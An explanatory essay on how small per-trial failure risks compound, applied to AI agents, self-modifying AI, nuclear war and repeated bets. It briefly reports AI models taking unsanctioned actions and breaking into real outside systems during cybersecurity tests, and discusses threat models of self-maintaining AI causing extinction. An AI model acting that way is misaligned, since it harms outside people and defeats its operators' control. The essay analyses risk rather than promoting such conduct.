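# Can repetition or fallback controls justify a small failure risk in high-stakes AI systems?

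## What does it mean to accept a small failure risk on each trial?

Reliability engineering studies how often systems such as aircraft, power stations, bridges and software fail, and how to make them fail less often. Reliability engineers assume that almost anything people build will fail sometimes. They ask how probable a failure is over a stated period of use, and whether that probability is low enough for what is at stake. Anyone who keeps using a system knowing that it can fail accepts a failure risk.

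Engineers have begun to ask the same question about AI. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts older reliability engineering methods to AI models and to AI agents, which are models that act on their own through software tools. AI is a difficult case because people may use one model millions or billions of times. A failure that is very unlikely on any single use can therefore still happen every day.

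### Trials and the probability of failure

A trial is one use of a system in which it can succeed or fail, such as a flight, an hour of operation, a question to a chatbot or a task for an agent. The per-trial failure probability, p, is the chance that the system fails on one trial. The cumulative failure probability is the chance of at least one failure in n trials.

The simplest way to get from one to the other is to assume that p is the same on every trial and that the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds of another. The system gets through a single trial with probability 1 - p. It gets through two with probability (1 - p) × (1 - p), and through n of them with probability (1 - p)^n. Either it gets through them all or it fails at least once, so:

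cumulative failure probability = 1 - (1 - p)^n

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 - p is very nearly -p. That makes (1 - p)^n very nearly e^(-np), where e is about 2.718, and the formula becomes:

cumulative failure probability ≈ 1 - e^(-np)

When the failure risk p on each trial is small, the probability of at least one failure in n trials depends almost entirely on the product np. Taking a one-in-a-thousand risk a thousand times gives almost the same probability as taking a one-in-a-billion risk a billion times. The product is also the expected number of failures, and when it is well below 1, it roughly equals the probability of at least one failure.

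Suppose that an AI agent takes a seriously harmful action in one task in a million, and that it does a million tasks a day. It then takes an average of one seriously harmful action a day (np = 1), and the chance of at least one in a given day is 1 - e^(-1), or about 63%. Over the first hour, or some 42,000 tasks, the chance is only about 4%. About 37% of days have no seriously harmful action, another 37% have exactly one, and the remaining 26% have two or more.

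A million tasks a day is a realistic figure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the traffic of deployed language models at billions of queries a day. A typical test set has only hundreds or thousands, which is one reason p is hard to measure.

They also drop the assumption that p is the same every time. Some queries are much more likely than others to cause bad behaviour, so they give each query its own probability, p_1, p_2 and so on. The cumulative failure probability is then 1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)...(1 - p_n), and much of it often comes from the few queries with the largest probabilities. An average can hide this. Suppose one of the day's million tasks is certain to cause a harmful action and the rest carry no risk. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of a harmful action that day is 100%. For a fixed list of independent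 trials, unequal risks never give a lower cumulative probability than equal risks with the same average, so 63% is the minimum for this average.

### Recoverable and irrecoverable failures

A failure is recoverable if someone can make good the loss and the trials can go on. If nobody can make good the loss, the failure is irrecoverable and the series of trials may end there. Whether a failure is recoverable often depends on the system's surroundings. If an agent deletes a hospital's records, the failure is recoverable where a working backup exists and may be irrecoverable where none does. Pan and colleagues therefore treat recoverability as something to measure separately, by asking whether the operators can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure.

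For recoverable failures, the natural measure is the expected number of failures, np, multiplied by their average severity. Pan and colleagues propose a simple measure of this kind, the probability of a violation times its expected severity. They add that severity in AI agents is commonly heavy-tailed, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic. The average is therefore unreliable, because it may depend almost entirely on cases that nobody has seen yet.

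For irrecoverable failures, the chance of even one matters more than the expected number, because there may be no later trials over which to average. If the harmful action by the agent with a million tasks is a payment to the wrong account, which a bank can reverse, its operator might budget for one a day. If the action can't be undone, the operator should focus on the 63% chance that it happens at least once.

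### One in a million of what?

To interpret a failure risk of "one in a million," readers need to know what counts as a failure, under what conditions the system runs, and how many trials there were.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) shows how much the definition of failure can matter. Broadwater put 90 risky prompts to several language models, 100 times each, and had an automated judge label every answer. The table gives failures per 100,000 queries for two small open models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B.

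| What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.25 |
| Harmful answers and failures to refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.37 |
| Harmful answers, failures to refuse and gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.49 |

The answers are the same in every row. Gemma failed to refuse in about 14% of its answers and produced essentially no gibberish, while about 6% of GPT-OSS's answers were gibberish. Whether gibberish counts as a failure depends on the use, since it is a nuisance in a chat window but could kill someone in software that passes instructions to a drug pump.

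Conditions of use can change the failure rate much more. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%.

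Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) notes that the three incidents spanned six runs, so the rate counted by runs is one in 23,500. Anthropic later found a fourth incident that the first search had missed, and extended the search to about 481 million transcripts without finding anything else as severe. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million.

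The rates of 21% and one in 120 million can both be correct. They come from different models and use different definitions of an incident. Most importantly, many of the 481 million transcripts come from work unrelated to hacking, where a break-in was hardly possible. Including trials in which a system had no real opportunity to fail makes the failure rate look smaller. For a hacking test with internet access and the safeguards turned off, 21% is a better starting estimate, even though it comes from a small sample.

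A bare count of failures is no better, because it leaves out the amount of use over which they occurred, which reliability engineers call exposure. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo reported 224 disengagements (exits from autonomous mode) and Zoox reported 58. But Waymo's cars had driven about 2.7 million miles and Zoox's fewer than 100,000, so Zoox had about seven times as many disengagements per mile.

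The unit used to measure exposure is partly a matter of choice. If an agent makes a hundred tool calls in each task, a risk of one in a million per task is about one in a hundred million per call, though the system is equally safe either way. Aviation regulators ask that a catastrophic failure condition be rarer than about one in a billion per flight hour. Comparing an AI system with an airliner therefore requires deciding how many tasks to treat as equivalent to one flight hour.

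### Chance in the world and uncertainty about the system

A single value of p can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance, which engineers call aleatory uncertainty. Even someone who knew everything useful about a coin could not say how the next toss will land. The other, epistemic uncertainty, is ignorance about which system one has, as when nobody has checked whether the coin is bent. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) describes the first as a property of the structure and the second as belonging to the observer. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) more pragmatically classifies uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model.

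Li and colleagues consider a structure whose strength and load vary randomly around averages of 50 and 20 units. If those figures are exactly right, its failure probability is 0.27%. But an engineer has to estimate them from limited data, so the failure probability is uncertain too. If the average strength were 45 instead, the same formula would give about 1%.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a training lecture on risk assessment, cites three failures in 713 trials for explosive valves and 214 in 75,452 for emergency diesel generators. The observed rates are similar, at 0.42% and 0.28%. But the data let us estimate the generators' true rate quite precisely, while the valves' true rate could easily be half or double the observed one.

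Two agents with the same failure risk on a single task can carry different risks over many tasks, depending on whether they fail at random or because of a hidden flaw. Suppose one operator knows that an agent takes a harmful action at random on one task in a million. A second operator has an agent that will probably never take one, but there is a 1% chance that it has a hidden flaw that makes it do so on one task in 10,000. Both operators face the same risk on the first task, since 1% of one in 10,000 is one in a million, and both can expect an average of one harmful action over a day of a million tasks. But the first operator has a 63% chance of at least one harmful action that day, while the second has only about a 1% chance. If the second agent does have the flaw, it will take around a hundred harmful actions that day.

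So the second operator should calculate the cumulative probability separately for each system they might have, then average the results, weighted by how probable each system is, instead of putting the average p into the formula. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lecture treats a coin of unknown bias the same way.

### Independent and correlated failures

Two failures are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the chance of the other. Correlated failures happen together more often than they would if they were independent.

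If someone tosses two ordinary coins separately and counts tails as failure, each coin fails half the time, both fail a quarter of the time, and at least one fails three quarters of the time. Now suppose a faulty press made either two double-headed coins or two double-tailed coins, with equal probability. For someone who has not looked at them, each coin still has a 50% chance of failing. But they fail together or not at all, so the chance that both fail is 50%, and so is the chance that at least one does. A milder fault gives a result in between. If both coins land tails 80% of the time or both land tails 20% of the time, with equal probability, the chance that both fail is 34%.

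The two coins don't affect each other, but they are correlated because they share an origin that the observer does not know about. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen make the general point that epistemic uncertainty can introduce dependence among random events. Such dependence is easy to miss in AI, where thousands of copies of one model run side by side without communicating. Broadwater treats repeated answers as independent for convenience, and warns that if they are correlated, the error estimates may be too optimistic.

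Correlation helps someone who needs both coins to land heads, because the faulty press cuts the chance of failure from 75% to 50%. But it hurts someone who needs only one head and keeps the second coin as a spare, since their chance of failure doubles from 25% to 50%.

### Four arguments for accepting the risk

There are several arguments for using a system despite a small p. One is repetition, where the gains from many successes outweigh the losses from rare failures over enough trials. Another is redundancy, where more than one part can do the same job, so harm occurs only if all of them fail at once. A third is a fallback control, a separate mechanism that detects a failure or a dangerous state and takes over, blocks or stops the main system. A fourth is fail-safe design, where the system's failures leave it in a state that does no serious harm.

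## What happens to a small risk when it is taken again and again?

Repetition lets the gains from a system add up, but it also gives the system more chances to fail. Any risk above zero ends in failure if it stays the same and people take it often enough. If the risk keeps falling, whether failure eventually happens depends on how fast it falls.

### When is eventual failure certain?

The formula 1 - (1 - p)^n applies when every trial carries the same risk p. To let the risk change, write h_k for the conditional hazard at trial k, which is the chance of failure on that trial given that there has been no failure so far. To get through n trials, a system has to get through the first, then the second having got through the first, and so on. Therefore:

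chance of no failure in n trials = (1 - h_1)(1 - h_2)...(1 - h_n)

This holds even if the trials aren't independent. If an early trial affects a later one, or if they all depend on the same hidden flaw, the hazards already include the effect.

As n grows, the product approaches the chance of never failing. If every hazard is below 1, that chance is zero exactly when the sum h_1 + h_2 + h_3 + ... is infinite.

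The proof uses the fact that 1 - h is at most e^(-h). The chance of no failure is therefore at most e^(-sum of the hazards), which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, there is some trial after which the remaining hazards add up to less than 1/2. The chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the hazards, so a system that reaches this point has a better than even chance of never failing afterwards. It also has some chance of reaching this point, because no earlier hazard equals 1. The chance of never failing is therefore above zero.

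The table compares three systems that all start with a 1% risk. It gives the cumulative failure probability.

| Trials | Constant 1% | 1%, falling by a tenth each trial | 1% divided by k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.3% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 5.1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 9.5% | 13% |
| 1 billion | almost 100% | 9.5% | 19% |
| No limit | 100% | 9.5% | 100% |

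If the hazard stays at 1% per trial, the sum of the hazards reaches 1 after 100 trials and 10 after 1,000, and it grows without limit. If the hazard starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each time, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, the sum never exceeds 0.1, however many trials there are. If the hazard on trial k is 1% divided by k, giving 1%, 0.5%, 0.33% and so on, it also shrinks towards zero, but too slowly to keep the sum finite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... is infinite.

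Even when failure is eventually certain, it can be very far off. The system with a risk of 1% divided by k needs about 7 × 10^29 trials to reach a 50% chance of having failed. At a billion trials a second, that would take more than a thousand times the age of the universe. For roughly its first 12,600 trials, it is less likely to have failed than the system whose eventual risk is 9.5%. Anyone who plans to use a system for a limited time should therefore add up the hazards over that time rather than rely on the infinite limit.

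### Is nuclear war inevitable?

People have long applied the argument from endless repetition to nuclear weapons. In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C.P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty", as the political scientist Joseph Nye recalls in *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (The Strategist, 2022). No nuclear war occurred in that decade, but others took up the reasoning.

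Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who had helped invent public key cryptography, presents the argument about repeated risk as a proof in *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (1985). He describes the world as being in one of two states, armed defence or global war. Before nuclear weapons, the world could move between them, entering global war in 1914 and 1939 and leaving it in 1918 and 1945. Hellman argues that people should now treat global war as a state the world cannot leave, which mathematicians call an absorbing state. Every crisis, small war or day on which a computer could malfunction carries some chance of leading to global war.

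Taking a small risk repeatedly is like playing Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin each time, the player has a 17% chance of dying on the first pull, 67% within six pulls and 97% within 20. More chambers only delay the player's death. In *Nuclear War*, Hellman gives the example of a revolver with 600 chambers, fired once a day. The player might last for years, but has about a 5% chance of dying in the first month. Hellman therefore held that lowering the risk of war was not enough, and that humanity would have to reach a state in which war was no longer possible.

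Hellman's proof holds if the number of chambers is fixed, but it fails for his further claim that it does not matter "whether the probability varies with time". If a revolver starts with one bullet and 100 chambers, a gunsmith could add chambers after every pull so that each pull is 10% less risky than the last. Someone who pulls the trigger forever would then have a better than 90% chance of surviving, even though the gun always has a bullet in it.

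Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) showed in *The Probability of Nuclear War* that if the yearly risk of war falls by the same proportion every year, the eventual probability of war is below 1, whatever the starting risk. If the risk does not fall, or if the yearly percentage reductions themselves shrink at a constant rate, the eventual probability is 1. Suppose a 1% risk falls by 10% in the first year, 9% in the second, 8.1% in the third, and so on. The yearly risk levels off at about 0.36%, so war is eventually certain.

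Avenhaus and colleagues stress that how fast the risk falls matters even more than how high it starts. A risk that starts at 1% and falls by 10% a year gives the eventual probability of 9.5% in the table. Doubling the starting risk to 2% roughly doubles that probability, to 18%. Keeping the starting risk at 1% but slowing the decline to 1% a year raises it to 63%.

Nye's article in The Strategist quotes a similar calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. Garwin starts with a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, cuts it by a fifth each year, and gets a 5% probability that war ever happens. If the risk instead halved every year, that probability would be only about 2%. The yearly risk would still never reach zero, a point Nye attributes to people who want to abolish nuclear weapons.

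Nye himself objects that comparing nuclear war to coin flips wrongly treats the years as independent. He argues that war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had made it so likely in 1962. This is a good reason to doubt that the yearly risk is constant, but it doesn't show that the yearly risks have a finite sum. If the risk drops after each crisis and then climbs back, the sum is still infinite.

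The risk sometimes rises again. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) estimates that the world was playing nuclear Russian roulette once every fifteen years before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and once a year during the war. With one bullet in a six-chambered revolver, the annual risk rises from about 1.2% to 17%.

Nobody knows whether the risk will fall fast enough over the coming centuries, but Hellman's later argument does not depend on this because it covers a single lifetime. Hellman and Cerf (2021) disagree in *An existential discussion* about whether to put a number on the risk of nuclear war at all. Hellman rules out 10% a year as too high, since the world had gone about 60 years without a nuclear war. He rules out 0.1% as too low, because it would mean that current policies could last about a thousand years, and he would expect about ten crises as serious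 as the Cuban Missile Crisis in that time. That leaves about 1% a year, give or take a factor of three.

If the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year, a child with a life expectancy of 85 years has a 57% chance of experiencing one. At 0.3% a year the chance is 23%, and at 3% it is 92%. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, uses a constant rate for such estimates even though he thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk since 1955. He does so because nobody can tell when the next such month will come. A constant rate is reasonable over a few decades, but it can't support a claim about all future time.

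Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, thinks the numbers are unnecessary because any positive risk of a global nuclear exchange is unacceptable. Hellman now disagrees, and writes that a risk of one in 100 million a year, about that of an extinction-level asteroid, would be acceptable. His 1985 argument implied that even this risk would make war inevitable, but the chance of war during an 85-year life would be less than one in a million.

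### An AI that rewrites itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument about AI systems that improve themselves by changing their own code. Such a system might make a billion changes. If each change has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of damaging the system's goals, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If the risk per change is one in 100 million, that chance rises to 99.995%.

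Yudkowsky (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, concludes that self-modification must not carry a significant "conditionally independent" chance of catastrophe at each step, meaning a new chance of disaster that remains however well the earlier steps went. He asks that the total risk not grow with the number of changes, though he does not ask for it to be zero.

This is why Yudkowsky is interested in mathematical proof. If an AI checks each new version of itself on a set of test problems, it learns how well the version does on average, but the tests may miss a rare and disastrous error, and the AI runs that risk again with every change. If it instead proves from a set of axioms that the new version will keep its goals, the conclusion is as reliable as the axioms. The axioms may be wrong, but that is a single risk for the whole series. Yudkowsky thinks proofs could work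 here because the inside of a computer chip is highly deterministic compared with the outside world.

It is also hard to prove that agents will keep similar goals when they build successors, which build successors in turn. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the problem of how the first agent can trust the rest to do so. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An agent therefore has trouble proving that it can trust a successor that reasons from the same axioms. Yudkowsky and his co-workers found partial workarounds for simple logical agents, but left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results for agents that maximise expected utility.

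Yudkowsky himself says the 2013 work is very far from how a realistic AI would operate, but the situation it concerns has come closer. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic document on its 2026 models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that refers to "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development".

One objection to Yudkowsky's argument, from the online forum LessWrong, is that a bug need not survive a billion changes. The designers may miss it in the first version of an AI, but they or the AI itself may find it in the fourth or the tenth. If so, the hazards fall over time, and the outcome depends on whether the bug is fixed before it causes a catastrophe. If each change carries a 1% chance that the bug causes a catastrophe, a 9% chance that someone fixes it first, and a 90% chance that nothing happens, the total chance of catastrophe approaches 10% as the changes accumulate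 but never exceeds it.

But the 9% estimate may be far too optimistic. A bug in the part of the AI that evaluates its own code could make it mislabel bugs, including that one. If the chance of a fix at each change is only 0.1%, the chance of catastrophe is about 91%. Fixing a program's errors is also different from restoring its goals, because an AI whose goals have drifted may learn exactly what its designers intended without being motivated to pursue it. And if new changes keep introducing bugs at a steady rate, the hazards stop falling and eventual failure is certain again.

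A more mathematical reply is that one can bound the total risk without proving each step safe. Give the AI's condition a score between 0 and 1, where 0 means catastrophe and is permanent. Now require that at every step the expected next score, given everything so far, is at least as high as the current one. Mathematicians call such a sequence a submartingale. Under this rule, the expected score at any later time is at least the starting score. And since no score can be above 1, the expected score is never more than the chance that the AI has avoided catastrophe. So:

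chance of avoiding catastrophe ≥ expected later score ≥ starting score

An AI that starts with a score of 0.9 has at most a 10% chance of ever failing, even if every step is partly random. Under the rule, it may first take a 1% risk of catastrophe only if success would raise its score to at least 0.9/0.99, or about 0.909. It can take ten such risks in a row, but the rule forbids an eleventh because that would require a score above 1.

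Critics of this idea asked what the score would measure and where its guarantees would come from. Statistical tests, for instance, may become invalid whenever the AI meets a new kind of situation. So far, the submartingale mostly restates what a safe self-modifying AI would have to achieve. But it also suggests that such an AI would take a risk now only if it expected to learn enough to reduce its later risks by at least as much.

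### A shared flaw or a fresh chance each time

Other critics doubted that failures of self-modification could be independent. They argued that a design flaw that corrupts the AI's changes would be present at every change, and that without such a flaw, a billion changes would be no more dangerous than one.

The total risk depends heavily on whether failures are independent across trials. If each trial has an independent 1% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 100 trials is about 63%. If there is instead a 1% chance that the system has a flaw that always causes failure, the total stays at 1%, because a system that passes the first trial doesn't have the flaw.

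There are many cases in between. In each row of the next table, the system may have a flaw, it fails only if it has one, and the risk of failure on a single trial averages 1%.

| Chance of a flaw | Failure risk per trial if flawed | 10 trials | 100 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| 100% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |

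The cumulative probability cannot exceed the chance that the flaw exists. If the trials continue after a failure, all four systems average one failure per 100 trials, but a shared flaw concentrates the failures in the systems that have it.

The conditional hazards show the same thing. If there is a 10% chance of a flaw that causes failure on a tenth of trials, the hazard starts at 1%. As long as no trial fails, it falls to 0.41% on the tenth trial and about 0.006% on the fiftieth, because a run without failures is evidence that there is no flaw. The hazards have a finite sum, and the chance of ever failing is 10%, the same as the chance that the flaw exists.

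Uncertainty about a rate has a similar effect. If the true risk of nuclear war is equally likely to be 0.3% or 3% a year, the two ends of Hellman's range, the chance of war over 85 years is about 58%. Using the average rate of 1.65% would give 76%.

For a given average risk, correlation between successive trials therefore helps when a single failure would be irrecoverable. But the risk can keep growing even when it comes from a fixed flaw. An AI's design might lead it to accept a one-in-ten-billion chance of damaging its goals at each change, to save computing power on further checks. The design is a single shared flaw, but each change carries a fresh risk, so after ten billion changes the chance of damage is 63%.

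The same can happen with an AI that never changes. Suppose its goals are right, but 1% of all questions would cause it to give a harmful answer. If users pick their questions at random, each question is a new draw from the same set, and the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 questions is again 63%. If they pick one question at random and ask it 100 times, and the AI always answers it the same way, the chance is 1%. Whether a risk compounds therefore depends on what changes between trials as well as on whether the flaw is fixed.

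### Is a self-maintaining AI over 99% likely to end in extinction?

In 2024 the protest group Stop AI claimed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a more than 99% probability of causing human extinction. One of its organisers, Remmelt Ellen, defended the figure partly with an argument from repetition in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (Ellen, 2024). Ellen takes AGI to be machinery that can do all the work needed to keep itself in existence. Complex machinery that interacts with the world sometimes fails in ways that nobody foresaw. Ellen holds that no control system could detect and correct all the harmful effects, so failures would build up towards lethality "at some unknown rate" and, given enough time, the probability of extinction would pass 99%.

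Not knowing the yearly risk of extinction is a serious gap, because that rate determines how quickly the cumulative risk grows. At a constant 1% a year, the cumulative risk passes 99% after about 460 years, while at one in a million a year this takes about 4.6 million years. If the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough, the cumulative risk never reaches 99%.

A critic on LessWrong asked why failures should accumulate. The critic argued that semiconductor factories have failures constantly, but people and automated systems notice and correct them before they build up and kill everyone in the factory. Ellen answered that factories depend on living workers, and on much of the human economy for materials, energy and machines. A factory that was too dangerous to people could not keep running. A self-maintaining AI would not need people, so this pressure to keep them safe would disappear, leaving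 only the AI's internal controls.

That answer shows that the record of factories is weak evidence about machinery that can run without humans, but not that the controls' risk of failure would add up to certainty. Ellen appeals to limits on how well any control system can model a more complicated world. Such limits might mean that the yearly risk is never zero, but the total can still stay small if the yearly risk falls fast enough, which Hellman's proof missed. To get to 99%, Ellen needs a reason why the yearly risk would stay above some fixed level, or at least fall too slowly to keep the total small.

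He offers one in a separate argument about evolution. Parts of the machinery that are better at getting themselves maintained and copied would spread, and the conditions that suit them, such as extreme temperatures and unusual chemicals, would be deadly to humans. On this view, the danger would grow over time. The critic replied that people could change the incentives so that harmless systems do better, for example by designing the AIs' motivations, constraining their actions and building institutions that reward cooperation. The critic also pointed out that respected scientists often get evolutionary arguments wrong, which is a reason not to put 99% confidence in one.

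Another participant in the dispute was willing to suppose that any single AI has at least some fixed chance of going wrong each year. Even then, the participant argued, the AI could split itself into several roughly uncorrelated agents, each controlling a share of the resources. If one went wrong, the others could fight and contain it, much as a democracy can survive one person going mad when a dictatorship might not.

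Ellen doubted that the agents would stay separate. Humans have bodies with clear boundaries and exchange information slowly, but neither limit applies to the parts of a machine network. If one part takes over another, their failures become correlated. A part that gained an advantage might also grow too strong for the rest to contain. The two did not agree, and the participant who had proposed the split gave up on the exchange.

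Even if the agents did stay separate, splitting once would only postpone failure. If it cut the risk of catastrophe from 1% a year to a constant 0.01%, the chance of catastrophe over a century would fall from 63% to 1%, but over 10,000 years it would be back at 63%. To keep the overall risk low indefinitely, the agents would have to keep making themselves more reliable, fast enough that the remaining yearly risks added up to a small total.

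## Can many repetitions make a risky choice rational?

Gains accumulate over repeated trials, as do risks. If each success is worth enough, a long run of trials might seem worth accepting even when a single trial looks too dangerous. People who argue this way often appeal to the law of large numbers, a theorem about how averages behave as the number of trials grows.

### What the law of large numbers guarantees

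A bet on a fair coin that pays $200 on a win and costs $100 on a loss has an expected gain of $50. By the law of large numbers, as someone makes more independent bets of this kind, the probability that their average gain per bet is close to $50 approaches 1, however narrowly "close" is defined.

Repeating the bet makes the average result more predictable but the total less predictable. Going from one bet to a hundred reduces the standard deviation (a common measure of spread) of the average from $150 to $15. The standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of bets, from $150 to $1,500, and the worst possible loss rises from $100 to $10,000.

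The bettor also has to know the odds. If the coin may be biased, the average result per bet still settles down, but it may settle on a loss. Similarly, if an operator's AI agent may have a hidden flaw, running more tasks can reveal the flaw but can't average out its effects.

### The colleague who wanted a hundred bets

The economist Paul Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), recalls offering some colleagues a bet over lunch in which they would win $200 or lose $100 on a coin toss. One refused because he would feel the loss of $100 more than the gain of $200, but said he would accept if he could make a hundred such bets. He would then lose money overall only if he won fewer than 34 of the hundred tosses. Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, puts the chance of that at one in 2,300.

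Samuelson thought the colleague was making a mistake. The probability of coming out ahead doesn't reflect how much you could lose. Few people would accept a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million, even though they would probably come out ahead.

Samuelson also proved a theorem about the colleague's choice. If someone would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth that a series of bets could bring them to, they should also refuse the series, however long it is. The theorem assumes expected utility theory, in which a rational person gives each outcome a number for how much it is worth to them (its utility), weights that number by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total.

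The proof is by induction. Imagine that the person has already made 99 bets. Whatever the results, they now have an amount of wealth at which they would refuse another bet, so adding the hundredth lowers their expected utility. A hundred bets are therefore worse than 99. By the same reasoning 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to one bet, which is worse than none. If W is the person's starting wealth, U is utility and S_n is the total won or lost in n bets, then:

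E[U(W + S_n)] < E[U(W + S_(n-1))] < ... < E[U(W + S_1)] < U(W)

For example, suppose that every $100 lost doubles how badly off someone is, and every $100 gained halves it. If they start at a badness of 1, losing $100 on a single bet takes them to 2, and winning $200 takes them to 1/4. The average is 1.125, which is worse than where they started, so they refuse. Each further bet multiplies the average by 1.125, so after a hundred bets it is about 130,000. More than 99% of that average comes from series with fewer than 20 wins, which together have a probability of less than one in a billion.

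Anyone who refuses the single bet at all these wealth levels has very strange preferences. Thoma calculates in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* that once they are $2,000 richer, another dollar can be worth at most 0.2% of what a dollar was worth to them just before. Some economists have concluded that expected utility theory must be wrong if it tells such a person to refuse the hundred bets. But the theorem applies only to someone who would refuse the single bet at all these wealth levels, and Samuelson warned in a footnote against applying it more widely. If single bets become acceptable at higher incomes, and losses at lower incomes are not infinitely bad, a long series may be worth taking even for someone who would refuse one bet today.

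### Adding risks and dividing them

Samuelson thought the colleague really wanted to split the risk into smaller pieces, and so should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2.

| | One bet of $100 | 100 bets of $100 | 100 bets of $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | $50 | $5,000 | $50 |
| Standard deviation | $150 | $1,500 | $15 |
| Worst possible loss | $100 | $10,000 | $100 |
| Chance of losing money | 50% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

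The hundred small bets have the same expected gain and worst loss as the single large one, but their total result varies far less. Anyone who maximises expected utility, and whose utility changes smoothly with wealth, will accept a favourable bet if it is small enough, because each dollar is worth nearly the same to them over a small range of wealth.

Insurance works similarly. A company that insures twice as many ships doubles the most it can lose. If it also doubles its number of owners, the most each owner can lose stays the same, and a large loss becomes less likely. Samuelson concluded that insurers make each person safer mainly by dividing risks among more people, rather than by adding new risks.

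### Was the colleague wrong?

The colleague can refuse one bet and accept two for the same reason. Suppose that each dollar he loses from his present wealth matters 2.5 times as much to him as each dollar he gains. One bet is then worth 100 - 125 = -25, so he refuses it. Two bets give a 25% chance of gaining $400, a 50% chance of gaining $100 and a 25% chance of losing $200. They are worth 100 + 50 - 125 = 25, so he accepts them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because he would bet again once he had won $200.

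Ross (1999) argued in *Adding Risks* that such cases are common, and that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and "quite usual". Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, summarises Ross's conditions as a limit on how bad losses can be and no limit on how much utility a person can gain by winning.

Whelan studied people who don't meet those conditions. Economists usually assume that people mind a given risk less as they get richer, and that their utility has no sudden kink at their present wealth. Under these assumptions, Whelan found that more repetitions make a small bet harder to accept. If a bet has an average gain of μ and a standard deviation of σ, a person accepts N of them only if their aversion to risk is below about:

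2μ / (σ² + Nμ²)

This limit falls as N rises, so the person must be richer to accept more bets. Whelan checked the result for larger bets with exact calculations. One of the utility functions was equivalent to -1/W, which makes running out of money infinitely bad. Someone with $400 is indifferent to one of Samuelson's bets, because the average of 1/600 and 1/300 is 1/400. Two bets would leave them with $800, $500 or $200, and the average of 1/W rises to about 1/390, which is worse. In whole dollars, the person needs $401 to accept one bet, $435 to accept two and $1,103 to accept eleven.

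The colleague, an MIT professor, was presumably much richer than that. Whelan considers someone with $10,001, just enough to cover a hundred losses. This person would need a risk aversion above 8.5 to refuse the hundred bets and above 48 to refuse the single bet, on a scale where the utility function -1/W scores 2. On Whelan's analysis, the colleague was right to want the hundred bets, but he should have wanted the single bet too.

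He may also have expected to be able to stop. Whelan cites a result by the economist Christian Gollier that people of this kind who would refuse a single bet will accept it as part of a series if they can quit after losing. The operator of an AI system can often do the same by withdrawing the system after a few recoverable failures, but this option doesn't help if the first failure is irrecoverable.

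Stefánsson objects to a different step in the theorem. This step assumes that a person who would refuse the hundredth bet whatever the first 99 bring should also prefer 99 bets to a hundred before any coin is tossed. Someone who cares about the overall spread of outcomes may reasonably deny this.

Stefánsson gives the example of a lottery with a hundred tickets. Option A pays $3,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and option B pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34. Neither pays on tickets 35 to 100. Before learning anything about the winning ticket, a cautious person may prefer A, because a 33% chance of $3,500 looks better than a 34% chance of $2,400. On learning that the winning ticket is among the first 34, the same person may prefer B, which is then certain to pay. If it is rational to have both preferences, it can also be rational to refuse one coin toss and accept a hundred.

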